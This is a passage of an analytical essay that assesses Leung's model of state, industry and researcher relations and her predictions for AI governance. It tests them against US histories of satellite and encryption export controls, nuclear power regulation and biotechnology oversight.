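This objection damages the conclusion as stated, but a narrower version still holds. A government can remove barriers at home while imposing export controls, since it may hope that both will keep the country ahead. Dependence and rivalry together give a state reasons to adopt transfer rules and to press companies into defence work, but no clear reason to adopt conduct rules. The case for conduct rules has to rest mainly on the state's interest in safety and on public concern, and public concern is the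 premise with the weakest historical support. It therefore seems better to treat the cases for transfer rules and defence work and for conduct rules as two arguments, since one could succeed while the other fails.

### The predictions for AI

Leung calls her predictions conservative by design, because they extend ordinary historical patterns and leave out exceptional events. She singles out three that went against common opinion in 2019.

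She expected the US government to treat AI increasingly as a security matter and to use **export controls** to keep technology, knowledge and skilled people from reaching its adversaries. The Commerce Department took a first step in November 2018, when it gave notice that it might control "emerging technologies", including a long list of AI techniques. But she also expected such controls to have limited effect on software, as they had on encryption products, and expected companies and scientists to resist them. A fair test of these predictions is whether controls on AI now cover much more than they did in 2019, and whether they restrict hardware more effectively than software.

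She expected AI companies to split into those that would sell to the state for defence and those that would refuse on ethical grounds. The willing ones would tend to be less visible, or less sensitive to public opinion. Her examples included Raytheon, a large weapons manufacturer, and Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy with an $886 million government contract for machine learning support. These examples are weak evidence, because established defence contractors were already expected to take defence contracts. Anduril, a young company that began work on Project Maven, plausibly in Google's place, is a slightly better example, though it too was in business to sell to the government. A more informative test is whether the developers of frontier models split among themselves. The prediction would fail that test if they all refused, or if they all agreed without any dispute.

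The prediction that **researchers would lose influence** was the boldest, because Google's staff had just won two disputes. They had protested successfully against Project Maven, and their objections had largely halted Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was developing for China. Leung thought these victories might be anomalies. Amazon kept selling facial recognition software to government customers after employees wrote to its chief executive in protest, and Microsoft kept its contracts with the immigration authorities despite a similar letter. She expected companies to gain power over researchers as they funded more of the research, and she thought that a growing supply of AI researchers might leave each one with less influence. She also expected the state to restrict researchers further through visa limits, deemed-export rules and reviews before publication.

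Leung's definition of researchers doesn't fit Google's engineers. It covers people at universities and non-profits, who lose influence in her model because the important work moves to companies. Google's engineers already worked for a company. If they lost influence, it would probably be because Google had stopped fearing that they would leave. Her cases offer little evidence on that. The closest is aerospace, where most researchers worked for the state or for companies, but Leung found no such conflict to study there.

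The model also implies that researchers will clash with companies more often even as the researchers' influence declines. The number of petitions would therefore be a poor measure of that influence, and how often companies give way would be a better one.

Leung names three ways AI might be an exception to her forecast. Its developers could become so rich that they hold unprecedented power. Tension between the United States and China could allow the government to direct the industry far more successfully than she predicted. And AI researchers, who may be unusually international and committed to a mission, could organise and gain influence. These exceptions depart from the forecast in opposite directions, and she gives no way of recognising them in advance, so a generous reader could fit almost any outcome to either the forecast or an exception. It is fairer to hold her to the forecast, and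 to count a world of dominant companies or powerful researchers as a failed prediction.

She also concedes that the model makes the pattern look deterministic when it may not be. People who see a damaging conflict coming can try to avoid it.

### How far to trust the method

Leung says she built the model from existing scholarship and what she calls "general intuition", then refined it to some extent against her historical cases. She also used those cases to test the model, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it than a fit with new cases would be.

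The model also fits some relationships better than others. Her summary table has 21 entries, covering seven relationships in each of three cases. All nine entries for synergies match the model, but only seven of the twelve for conflicts do. The entries for the state's efforts to stop companies from spreading technology match in all three cases. Four of the five mismatches concern public backlash against companies that sell to the state, or quarrels between researchers and companies. Her history therefore supports the model's prediction about export controls much better than its predictions about protest.

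To explain the mismatches, Leung afterwards identified three further factors: whether a technology began in defence or civilian work, whether the industry needs the state as a customer, and how exposed a company is to criticism. Each is plausible, but with only three cases, three extra factors can fit the mismatches even if they did not cause them. The first two also give reason to expect that AI companies will be harder to restrict than satellite makers. Leung suggests that governments may be less willing to constrain industries with civilian origins, and AI has civilian origins. She also finds that the state had unusual power over aerospace companies because they relied on government contracts, whereas AI developers earn most of their money elsewhere. She considers her evidence insufficient to test the effect of a technology's origins, so it is unclear how much to discount the forecast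 for AI.

All three historical cases are American. Leung chose the United States because it led in many critical technologies during much of the twentieth century, and because those industries have mostly had time to mature. This makes sense if the aim is to predict American policy. But the cases are less independent than they look, since they share a government and much the same export laws. That government's habit of using export controls could explain why they appear in all three cases, whatever the technology. Cases from Japan or France would have helped separate the effect of the technology from the effect of the country.

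Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 studies that look for lessons about AI in nuclear history. The review found similar warnings in them that history offers no direct counterfactuals, that a single case is a weak basis for a general rule, and that the surviving record may be biased. Hatz still considers such comparisons worthwhile because they supply useful concepts and show what is unlikely to work. Neither use requires the technologies to be closely alike. Much of Leung's model is useful in this way. Her list of resources and constraints would help describe the politics of AI even if every forecast were wrong. The forecasts depend on a closer resemblance between AI and the older technologies.

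Another limitation is that the model predicts only the direction of change. Leung's tables consist largely of arrows pointing up or down, without sizes or dates. The prediction that a company will be "increasingly constrained" would be true whether the government added one minor rule a year or took over most of the company's decisions. And because the predictions have no deadline, anyone can defend one that has not come true by saying it needs more time.

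The best reply to these criticisms is that Leung deposited the thesis at Oxford in November 2019, before governments had made most of the AI policy that could confirm or refute it. Philosophers of science distinguish between prediction and accommodation. In the early usage described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), a theory's consequence is a prediction if nobody had verified it when the theory was constructed, and an accommodation if somebody already had.

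Many people believe that evidence known beforehand supports a theory less strongly than evidence found afterwards, often because a theorist can keep adjusting a theory until it fits the known facts. *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher 1988) lists Leibniz, Whewell and Popper among those who have held this view. It remains contested, and according to *State of the field*, a survey of the debate, even its supporters largely agree that evidence known beforehand gives some support. On their view, what has happened since 2019 is stronger evidence than her historical cases, though those cases still count.

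Some of Leung's predictions extended trends she could already see, since the Commerce Department was considering controls on AI and companies differed over defence work. But her prediction that researchers would lose influence ran against the latest news, so its success or failure is more informative.

Strict export controls support Leung's model over the view that technology companies are too powerful to regulate, since someone who held that view would not have expected them. But someone who simply thought that Washington would withhold from China whatever China most wanted would have expected them too. To support her model in particular, restrictions would have to follow the sequence it describes, growing as a few companies come to dominate and typically increasing sharply after a public failure or misuse.

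## Satellites and encryption: limits on exports

In March 1999 the US government tightened its limits on satellite exports. Ten months later, after a two-decade fight, it largely gave up its limits on exporting encryption, the technology for keeping messages and data secret. Leung studied both industries. The satellite dispute roughly follows the sequence in her model, because the restrictions came after a well-publicised failure. Comparing the two cases may show what makes an industry easier or harder to control.

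### Help for Chinese rockets

Communications satellites are commercial products, but the rockets that carry them closely resemble long-range missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology last updated in 2003, traces most of China's Long March rockets to the booster of a single intercontinental missile. It also includes a CIA comparison of 11 kinds of technology, in which six were the same in launch rockets and missiles, four were similar, and one, the warhead, was unique to missiles.

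The Reagan administration decided in 1988 to let China launch American satellites. After the Chinese government crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989, each launch needed a presidential waiver. For some years the satellite makers were good at getting such limits eased. According to Leung, the Clinton administration imposed sanctions on China in August 1993 over missile sales to Pakistan, which halted several large contracts. After intensive lobbying, the administration granted exemptions by January 1994 and lifted the sanctions in October. In December President Clinton named the head of Hughes, a major satellite maker, to lead his Export Council. In 1996 he moved commercial satellites from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use list.

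Meanwhile, Chinese rocket failures had destroyed three American-built satellites, two made by Hughes (in 1992 and 1995) and one by Loral (in February 1996). Insurers wanted someone outside China to confirm what had gone wrong. In 1996 Loral chaired a review committee that met in California and Beijing, interviewed more than 100 Chinese engineers and technicians, and produced over 200 pages of data and analysis. The committee agreed with the Chinese investigators that a faulty solder joint in the guidance system had caused the 1996 failure, and gave China its report before Loral consulted the State Department. Hughes had gone further after the 1995 failure. According to a later Defense Department study, Hughes showed Chinese engineers serious flaws in how they calculated the forces on the fairing, the nose section that covers the satellite.

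American officials disagreed about whether any of this helped China's missiles. A classified 1997 Defense Department report is said to have concluded that it had harmed national security, but the CIA found no proliferation concerns at the time. The admiral commanding US forces in the Pacific thought that such transfers had improved the missiles "only incrementally". In a rebuttal that the Federation of American Scientists posted online (FAS, 1999), the Chinese side maintained that it had long experience in designing fairings and had not reinforced this one after the failure. China later reported 28 consecutive successful launches. That fits the suspicion that American advice had helped, but China had its own strong reasons to fix its rockets.

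The affair became a scandal in April 1998, when the New York Times reported that the Justice Department was investigating both companies. Loral's chairman had been the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in 1996, and President Clinton had approved another Loral launch two months before the story appeared. A Justice Department task force reportedly found no evidence that the chairman had corruptly influenced that decision. The House of Representatives set up a select committee under Christopher Cox to investigate. In the autumn of 1998, before the committee approved its report on 30 December, Congress passed a defence law that returned commercial satellites to the munitions list from 15 March 1999.

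The Loral case is weak evidence for the view, held by several people in Congress, that the relaxation of 1996 was to blame. Loral's committee met in April and May of that year, but the Commerce Department didn't take over licensing until November. The Hughes case is better evidence. Licensing of some satellites had already moved to Commerce by 1995, when one of its licensing officers cleared the report for China without consulting the State or Defense Departments. Congress therefore had a real gap to close, but the rule it used also covered sales to allies.

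The companies eventually settled with the State Department. Lockheed Martin agreed to a $13 million penalty in 2000 over a separate assessment of a Chinese rocket motor. Loral agreed to a $20 million penalty in 2002, and Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to $32 million in 2003. By then the Justice Department had dropped its criminal investigations of Loral and Hughes. According to Leung, the two companies paid largely to protect their chances of getting future export licences.

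### How much the rule cost

The 1999 rule treated communications satellites, their components and related research as munitions, whoever the buyer was. Leung reports that licensing delayed even screws for Intelsat, an international satellite operator, and that Telesat Canada bought from a French company in 2003 rather than from its usual American partners to avoid the risk of a licence problem. In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began advertising satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning not subject to the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations.

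American satellite makers lost a large part of the world market, though estimates vary widely. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, cites a fall from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. The Space Review gives a fall from 83% to 50%, and Breaking Defense gives one from about 70% to less than 30% by 2008. Many in the industry blamed the rule. The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* covered a study from early 2001 that attributed the decline mainly to export controls. In 2011, the trade expert William Reinsch called the share "permanently lost" in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry*.

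Hoffner shows that the rule was not to blame for the fall in the American share. By 2009 the share was returning to its earlier level, and in 2013 it reached 69%, the highest in his data, with the rule still in force. He attributes the fall instead to the dot-com crash, which bankrupted several American space companies just after the rule took effect, and to Europe and China, which had their own reasons to build up space industries. Via Satellite (2000) noted that worldwide revenue from making satellites had dropped from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999, and said it might be impossible to tell how much of the lost share was due to the controls. Via Satellite (2008) also blamed outsourcing.

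Hoffner's best point is that a fall in revenue in 2000 mostly reflects orders placed before the rule existed. The industry records revenue from a satellite in the year of its launch, often three years or more after the order. Hoffner also argues that the good years of 1996–98 reflect orders from the early 1990s, when satellites were still on the munitions list. This is less convincing because, according to The Space Review, the State Department had sole control only before 1992.

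The rule cost American companies some sales. In a survey led by the Air Force Research Laboratory, companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 because of licensing problems. That was equal to 17% of the industry's foreign sales but only about 1% of its total revenue. The companies had an interest in reporting a high figure. The loss was clearest in China. According to The Space Review, no operator there had since bought a satellite subject to US export rules. Without the rule, the American share might also have recovered sooner or gone higher.

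Robert Gates, the Defense Secretary, backed a general reform of export controls from 2009, and commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list in November 2014. Congress trusted allies with the technology but insisted that the embargo on China stay, so the department created a special category for satellites and their parts, which companies still could not sell there. Hoffner thinks keeping the embargo made the reform politically possible. The ban was still in place when he wrote in 2020.

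### The National Security Agency and the first standard

An encryption program scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying every possible key. Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all serious work on encryption. In the United States, this work was done by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two researchers at Stanford, published a method called public-key cryptography. It lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key, and internet commerce came to depend on it.

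The NSA tried to stop cryptography research from spreading. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recounts how an NSA employee warned an engineering institute that a presentation by Hellman and others could break export law. The researchers went ahead after the university's lawyers considered the matter. The agency also put a secrecy order on a Wisconsin professor's patent application, but withdrew it after he went public and his university protested. It then had to settle for a voluntary scheme in which researchers sent it their papers before publication. According to Leung, many academics took part, and the NSA suggested changes to fewer than a tenth of the papers.

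The National Security Agency (NSA) had more success with the Data Encryption Standard, the first encryption standard for both unclassified government information and private business. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the National Bureau of Standards invited designs in 1973 and again in 1974, and asked the NSA to help evaluate them. IBM submitted the winning design, and Leung reports that it cut the key to less than half its original length at the NSA's insistence. The bureau adopted the standard in 1977 with a 56-bit key. Many people suspected that the NSA wanted a key short enough for it to break. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke the standard with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

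### An export rule that worked at home

Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain how export law gave the government some of the power it had failed to get over research. They were not neutral, since Diffie had co-invented the technology and both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that opposed the controls, but their explanation is detailed and plausible. The State Department treated encryption as a munition, whether the customer was military or commercial. A supplier needed a separate licence for each customer, and approval could take months.

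No law stopped an American company from selling strong encryption to Americans. But a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it needed a product that it could export. Engineers have to design security into a product from the start, so making a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else was expensive. Selling two versions also made it obvious to foreign customers that they were getting the worse one. Many companies therefore sold the weak version to everyone. An export control is normally a transfer rule, but this one also changed what companies sold at home, as a conduct rule would, without Congress having to pass one.

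In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, to speed up export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer could break a 40-bit key in about a month, and a 56-bit key was about 65,000 times harder to break. Even 40-bit encryption could be a nuisance to the NSA if enough people used it, because the agency's equipment had to select messages for recording within a fraction of a second, which is difficult when they are scrambled.

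The Clinton administration then tried to make strong encryption acceptable by preserving the government's ability to decrypt it. Its Clipper chip of 1993, meant for telephones and similar devices, had an 80-bit key, with a copy held "in escrow" so that investigators could obtain it with a court order. The scheme was voluntary, but the State Department offered easier exports to companies that used the chip. All but two of the 320 public comments the government received were hostile. Companies doubted that any foreign buyer would want a device that US officials could unlock. Researchers at AT&T, which had agreed to build the chip into its products, found an easy way to bypass the escrow mechanism. Leung reports that the Justice Department agreed to buy 9,000 of the devices to start the market, and that fewer than 8,000 others were sold. A second version in 1996, with private companies holding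 the keys, did little better.

### Why the controls failed on software

Philip Zimmermann, a freelance programmer, released an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991. It used far longer keys than the export rules allowed, and it spread freely over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for several years and dropped the case in 1996. MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily, so a reader in another country could turn the pages back into a working program. The government never challenged the implicit claim that the constitutional protection of free speech covered the book, and Diffie and Landau suspect that the book helped to end the case.

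Daniel Bernstein made a similar argument in court. He had written an encryption algorithm and wanted to publish it, along with a program that used it. In 1995 he sued the government, arguing that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment by restraining speech before publication. A district court and then an appeals court panel agreed with him. These rulings put pressure on the government, but the law remained unsettled because the Supreme Court never ruled on the question.

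The commercial case for the controls was also weakening. One industry count in the 1990s found 210 encryption products from outside the United States and 288 American ones, and some American companies were supplying strong encryption through foreign subsidiaries. The National Academies concluded in their 1996 report that the controls had weakened many products sold in the United States itself. The administration relaxed the controls in stages. It moved most encryption to the Commerce Department in 1996, although the State Department's licensing staff moved with it. In 1998 it let companies export encryption to their overseas subsidiaries, and in January 2000 it allowed the export of most retail products. The terrorist attacks of September 2001 did not reverse this, according to the title of Diffie and Landau's paper, *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, even though fear of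 terrorists' communications had long been an argument for the controls. This counts against the part of Leung's model in which a frightening event gives the state momentum to restrict an industry.

Satellites were easier to control than encryption software. A satellite is a large object that officials can keep in the country, whereas anyone can copy a program and leave the original in place. American parts also brought foreign satellites under American rules. The best-selling "ITAR-free" satellite, built by the French firm Thales, turned out to contain American components whose suppliers had not obtained licences, and some of those suppliers paid fines. Programmers in Belgium needed no American parts to write encryption software, and a Belgian team designed the algorithm that the US government chose in 2000 to replace the Data Encryption Standard.

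Knowledge is hard to control in either industry. After Loral's committee handed over its report, the State Department could fine the company but could not get the information back. The important difference is between physical goods and information, and AI involves both, in the form of chips and model weight files.

The encryption controls partly succeeded, especially if the NSA's real aim was delay. They did little to stop determined users, who could download PGP. But most people use whatever security comes with the products they buy, and the controls kept that security weak for years. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the policy, call it "remarkably effective" in reducing the use of encryption at home and abroad. The FBI also thought the controls might well have slowed the spread of encryption products.

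### Surveillance and the locked iPhone

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents showing that the NSA had not given up its aim in 2000. It had secretly weakened commercial encryption products, worked with some companies, and tapped the links between Google's data centres and between Yahoo's without the two companies' consent. Leung cites a Reuters report that the NSA had a $10 million agreement with RSA, the company in the 1992 deal, to make a weak random-number generator the default in its products. Encryption programs use random numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys.

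The disclosures damaged the companies' reputations with customers. Cisco and Verizon reported losing business abroad, and in 2014 Apple and Google announced that their phones would encrypt data by default. The FBI wanted investigators to have a way to read the encrypted data, but in October 2015 the White House decided not to seek a law requiring one.

Two months later, a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI could not unlock an iPhone belonging to one of the killers. In February 2016 a federal court ordered Apple to help, but Apple refused because it would have had to write a new version of its operating system with weaker security. More than 40 technology companies supported Apple in court. The FBI dropped its request in March after finding another way into the phone. Apple's resistance is weaker evidence of corporate power than it looks, because no higher court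 decided whether the government could have forced the company to comply.

### Leung's three factors

Applied to these two industries, the factors that Leung added to account for departures from her model look like this:

| Factor | Satellites | Encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the technology | Defence | Defence |
| Companies' dependence on state orders | High | Low |
| Exposure to public criticism | Low | High for consumer brands, low for others |

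**Origin** cannot explain the different outcomes, because Leung classes both technologies as defence-first. One could class encryption as civilian because public-key cryptography came from university researchers. Origin would then fit the outcomes, but mainly because encryption was reclassified after the outcomes were known.

**Dependence on state orders** is a better explanation. According to Leung, aerospace companies usually need government contracts, while encryption companies get only a small part of their revenue from the government. But the satellite makers also relied on the government in the mid-1990s, when they got sanctions lifted and licensing moved to the Commerce Department. If anything, their dependence had been falling. By Leung's figures, commercial revenue from space passed government revenue for the first time in 1996, three years before the rule tightened. CSIS, a Washington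 think tank, later described activity in space as predominantly commercial.

The direction of cause is also uncertain. Breaking Defense argued that the export rules had made the American space industry depend almost entirely on military purchases. That is an exaggeration if Hoffner's figures are right, but the mechanism is plausible, since a company that loses foreign customers depends more on the customer at home. When Loral and Hughes settled, the threat that Leung describes was the loss of export licences rather than of government contracts. An encryption company with large foreign sales faced the same threat.

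**Selling to consumers** exposes a company to criticism, an explanation that fits events after 2013 well but the 1990s less well. After 2013, Apple and Google had famous brands and customers who cared about privacy, while less visible companies kept cooperating with the NSA. In the 1990s, one poll found that 80% of the public opposed the Clipper chip, but few people used encryption regularly, and software companies worried mostly about sales to foreign businesses. AT&T agreed to sell the chip even though it was one of the country's best-known consumer companies.

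None of the three factors explains when policy changed. The government loosened satellite controls in 1996, tightened them in 1999 and loosened them in 2014. The industry's origins stayed the same, and its customers changed too little to account for such sharp reversals. Hoffner points out that both relaxations came while government spending on space was falling and commercial launches were at record highs, which gave officials a reason to help companies sell abroad. But the same was true when Congress tightened controls. The new elements in 1998 were a scandal and a suspicion that China had gained from it.

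The factors therefore describe the two industries better than they explain what happened to them. We also cannot separate the effect of state orders from that of consumer sales using only two cases, because the industries differ on both. There is stronger evidence for the ease of copying, because within the encryption case the same export rules held back commercial products but could not contain PGP. Rivalry may also matter. The satellite rules targeted a named rival, and the part aimed at China outlasted the rest. The encryption rules were meant to preserve the NSA's ability to eavesdrop almost everywhere, and much of their burden fell on American companies and users, who had good reason to fight them.

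## Nuclear power and biotechnology: public fear and the rules that followed

The satellite and encryption disputes of the 1990s were mainly between companies and security officials, so they are a weak test of whether public concern leads governments to restrict companies. Nuclear power and biotechnology are stronger tests because many Americans have feared both. But a rule that follows a scare is not always a response to it, since scientists or security officials may have wanted the same rule for other reasons.

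### A monopoly opened to keep up with rivals

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear technology a government monopoly. With minor exceptions, only the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, could own fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs and reactors. Nearly all information about producing or using it was secret by default, and the worst breaches carried the death penalty. Congress wanted to keep the bomb from other countries, including Britain, whose scientists had helped build it. Public fear of nuclear power stations was not a factor, since none existed yet.

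Leung expects a state to legislate more as an industry matures. With nuclear power, the strictest law came before there was an industry, and Congress relaxed it in 1954 by letting private companies build and run reactors under licence. Competition between states, which had earlier justified the government monopoly, was part of the reason. The Soviet Union had tested its own bomb in 1949, so secrecy protected less than before, and both the Soviet Union and Britain were working on nuclear electricity. Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, warned in 1953 that countries short of energy would drift towards the Soviet Union if it developed nuclear electricity first.

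The 1954 law required the AEC both to promote nuclear power and to regulate its safety, and these jobs conflicted. According to the *History* published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over regulation, the AEC had to ensure safety without "excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry". In 1956 it let a group of utilities start building an experimental reactor near Detroit, although its own safety advisers doubted that anyone had shown the design to be safe. The car workers' union sued, and in 1961 the Supreme Court sided with the AEC.

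In March 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission gave Congress a study of reactor accidents. Its worst case was three thousand deaths and $7 billion in damage, according to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission timeline. Insurers would not cover anything near that sum, and reactor makers were unwilling to go ahead without protection. In September Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped liability for an accident at $560 million, or 8% of the worst-case damage, with the government paying up to $500 million of it. The companies had asked for this protection, and the official estimate of harm led Congress to grant it.

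The dispute in Detroit did have one lasting effect. In the same law, Congress required the AEC to hold public hearings on reactor licences and publish its safety advisers' reports. Few people took much notice of the hearings at first, but opponents of nuclear power later used them effectively.

### The end of the Atomic Energy Commission

By the early 1970s, utilities were ordering dozens of reactors and the opposition had become organised. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was failing to consider the environmental effects of new plants as the law required. The next year the AEC opened hearings, which lasted more than a year, on whether emergency cooling systems would work. The public campaign depended heavily on scientists. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, led the questioning, and some of the AEC's own laboratory researchers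 admitted to doubts.

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974, giving safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research to a separate energy agency. The NRC traces its founding to widespread criticism of the AEC's conflict of interest. That criticism explains why safety got its own agency, but the Arab oil embargo of 1973 probably explains the timing better, because President Nixon wanted a single agency to develop new energy sources.

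Security officials had more influence over exports. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States and other suppliers agreed on common export rules, and in 1978 Congress passed a law that tightened the conditions for nuclear exports. President Carter also halted plans for American companies to extract plutonium from used fuel, hoping that other countries would follow. His decision restricted how companies behaved, but the reasons were about security, so the two halves of the argument are less separate in practice than in theory. A government may restrict its own companies at home to persuade others not to build something.

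### Three Mile Island and the cancelled plants

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the cooling water, and about half the reactor core melted. Little radiation escaped, and most later studies found no clear effect on health. But two days into the accident the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and well over 100,000 people left the area.

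The NRC issued no new operating licences for about a year. It required better training for operators, clearer control rooms, and emergency plans that involved state and local governments. The industry set up its own inspection body, since an accident at one plant could now threaten the whole industry. This resembles Leung's model, in which a shocking event gives the government momentum to regulate. Accidents could also change the rules without much public alarm. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a serious fire by using a lit candle to check for air leaks, and the NRC later wrote new fire protection rules.

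Historians of the industry generally hold that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island worsened a slump in American nuclear power that high costs and weak demand had already begun, although many people blame the accident for the industry's collapse. American utilities had cancelled dozens of reactors before the accident. They ordered none for about three decades after 1978, and they eventually cancelled every one they had ordered after 1974. Electricity demand grew by about 7% a year until the oil shock of 1973 and much more slowly afterwards, while inflation and high interest rates made it very expensive to spend ten years building a plant. Utilities also cancelled many coal plants in the same period, for reasons unrelated to fear of a meltdown.

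Before the accident, voters were also less hostile to nuclear power than the size of the protests suggested. In 1976, seven states, including California, voted on measures to restrict it, and all seven measures lost. Support for new plants fell after 1979.

It is hard to say how much of the decline was due to opposition, because opposition also raised costs. When the NRC changed a safety rule, companies sometimes had to tear out finished work and pay interest on their loans while they did it. Some of those changes responded to critics and others to real engineering problems. The law also gave opponents a reason to argue about cost. States can take over regulating some radioactive by-products by agreement with the NRC, as ELR's *Atomic Energy Act (including the Price-Anderson Act)* explains, but the radiation safety of reactors is a federal matter. California nevertheless banned new reactors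 in 1976 until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1983 because California had justified it on economic grounds. The stated reasons for such decisions therefore overstate the role of cost and understate the role of fear.

Opposition clearly decided the outcome at Shoreham, on Long Island. The local utility finished a reactor there in the 1980s for about $6 billion. Rules adopted after Three Mile Island required the utility to have a workable evacuation plan. The county concluded that Long Island could not be evacuated in time and refused to take part in a plan, and the state supported the county. In 1989 the utility agreed to give up the plant, which never went into commercial operation.

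### Scientists write the first rules for biotechnology

In biotechnology, the scientists themselves raised the alarm. By 1973 biologists could splice genes from one organism into another using recombinant DNA techniques. Some worried that altered bacteria, such as those carrying genes from a tumour virus, might escape and infect people. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues worldwide to hold off on certain experiments. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to let most of the work resume under precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk. The precautions included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them.

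The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned many of these principles into guidelines in June 1976. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015), the guidelines came out on the same day that the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated, televised debate on a total ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT. The council settled for a temporary halt to the riskier experiments. A review board of local citizens then recommended allowing them with extra safeguards, and the city made that law in 1977.

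Members of Congress proposed more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978. Some would have extended the guidelines to private companies, and one would have created a national commission to regulate the research. Scientists who had supported the voluntary pause were horrified. The magazine Distillations quotes Berg telling a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous", while James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, called the pause "a silly emotional response". Universities and scientific societies lobbied hard against the bills, with new evidence that the laboratory strain of bacteria was unlikely to cause disease. None of the bills passed.

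NIH relaxed the guidelines instead, finishing the revision in December 1978. Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that a telegram supposedly from the Vatican arrived at the health secretary's office, announcing "Habemus regimen recombinatum". NIH loosened the rules further in later years as the feared accidents did not happen.

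Public alarm led to the introduction of bills and the passage of a local law in Cambridge. It may also have made scientists keener to show that they could regulate themselves. But the national rules stayed close to what the scientists had proposed, and they applied, and still apply, only to institutions that take NIH money. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing these guidelines with a policy on all biological hazards. The new policy would also be a condition of funding, according to NIH's summary of the changes (2026).

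### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators, and five people died. Congress responded with the Patriot Act of 2001 and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002, which require laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs and toxins, called select agents, to register with the government and their staff to pass a security check. The laws also barred citizens of countries on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism from handling these agents. Leung adds that the laws brought deemed-export rules and visa restrictions into biological research.

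These rules were much stronger than the NIH guidelines, because they also applied to private companies and carried criminal penalties. The public and security officials both wanted stricter controls, so it is unclear from this case whose concerns mattered more. The officials did start earlier, since Congress had begun to regulate shipments of these agents in 1996, after a man in Ohio ordered plague bacteria by post. Neither group understood the threat well. The FBI eventually concluded that an American scientist at an army laboratory sent the letters, and rules against foreign researchers would not have stopped him. He died before prosecutors could charge him, however, and some experts doubt the finding.

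As of November 2026, the select agent rules were still unusual in carrying enforceable penalties. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) found no other overarching federal law on biological safety or security with such penalties.

### Limits on risky pathogen research

In 2011 two research teams announced that they had altered a deadly bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Work that makes a pathogen more harmful or more contagious is often called gain-of-function research. A government advisory board asked the teams to withhold the details, then largely changed its mind. The government issued policies on such work in 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It also paused funding for some experiments from 2014 to 2017, after accidents at federal laboratories that did not involve such experiments.

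The COVID-19 pandemic made the public angry about this, because many Americans suspected the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, China. Senator Rand Paul proposed a board to oversee such research. His bill passed its Senate committee 11 to 2 in July 2025, but an earlier version had passed 8 to 1 and never reached a floor vote, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee* (2025).

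The executive branch acted without waiting for Congress. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), released in July, bars federal agencies from funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research, defined as work that is likely to make a germ more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, among other outcomes, and that could have serious consequences for society. An independent board must review borderline projects. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director presented the ban as fulfilling a pledge to the American public.

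Rivalry also influenced the policy. The ban on gain-of-function research applies everywhere, but in "countries of concern" agencies may not fund any life sciences research, however harmless the experiment. The policy exempts purely computational work, such as designing a new organism with software, unless a country or institution of concern is involved.

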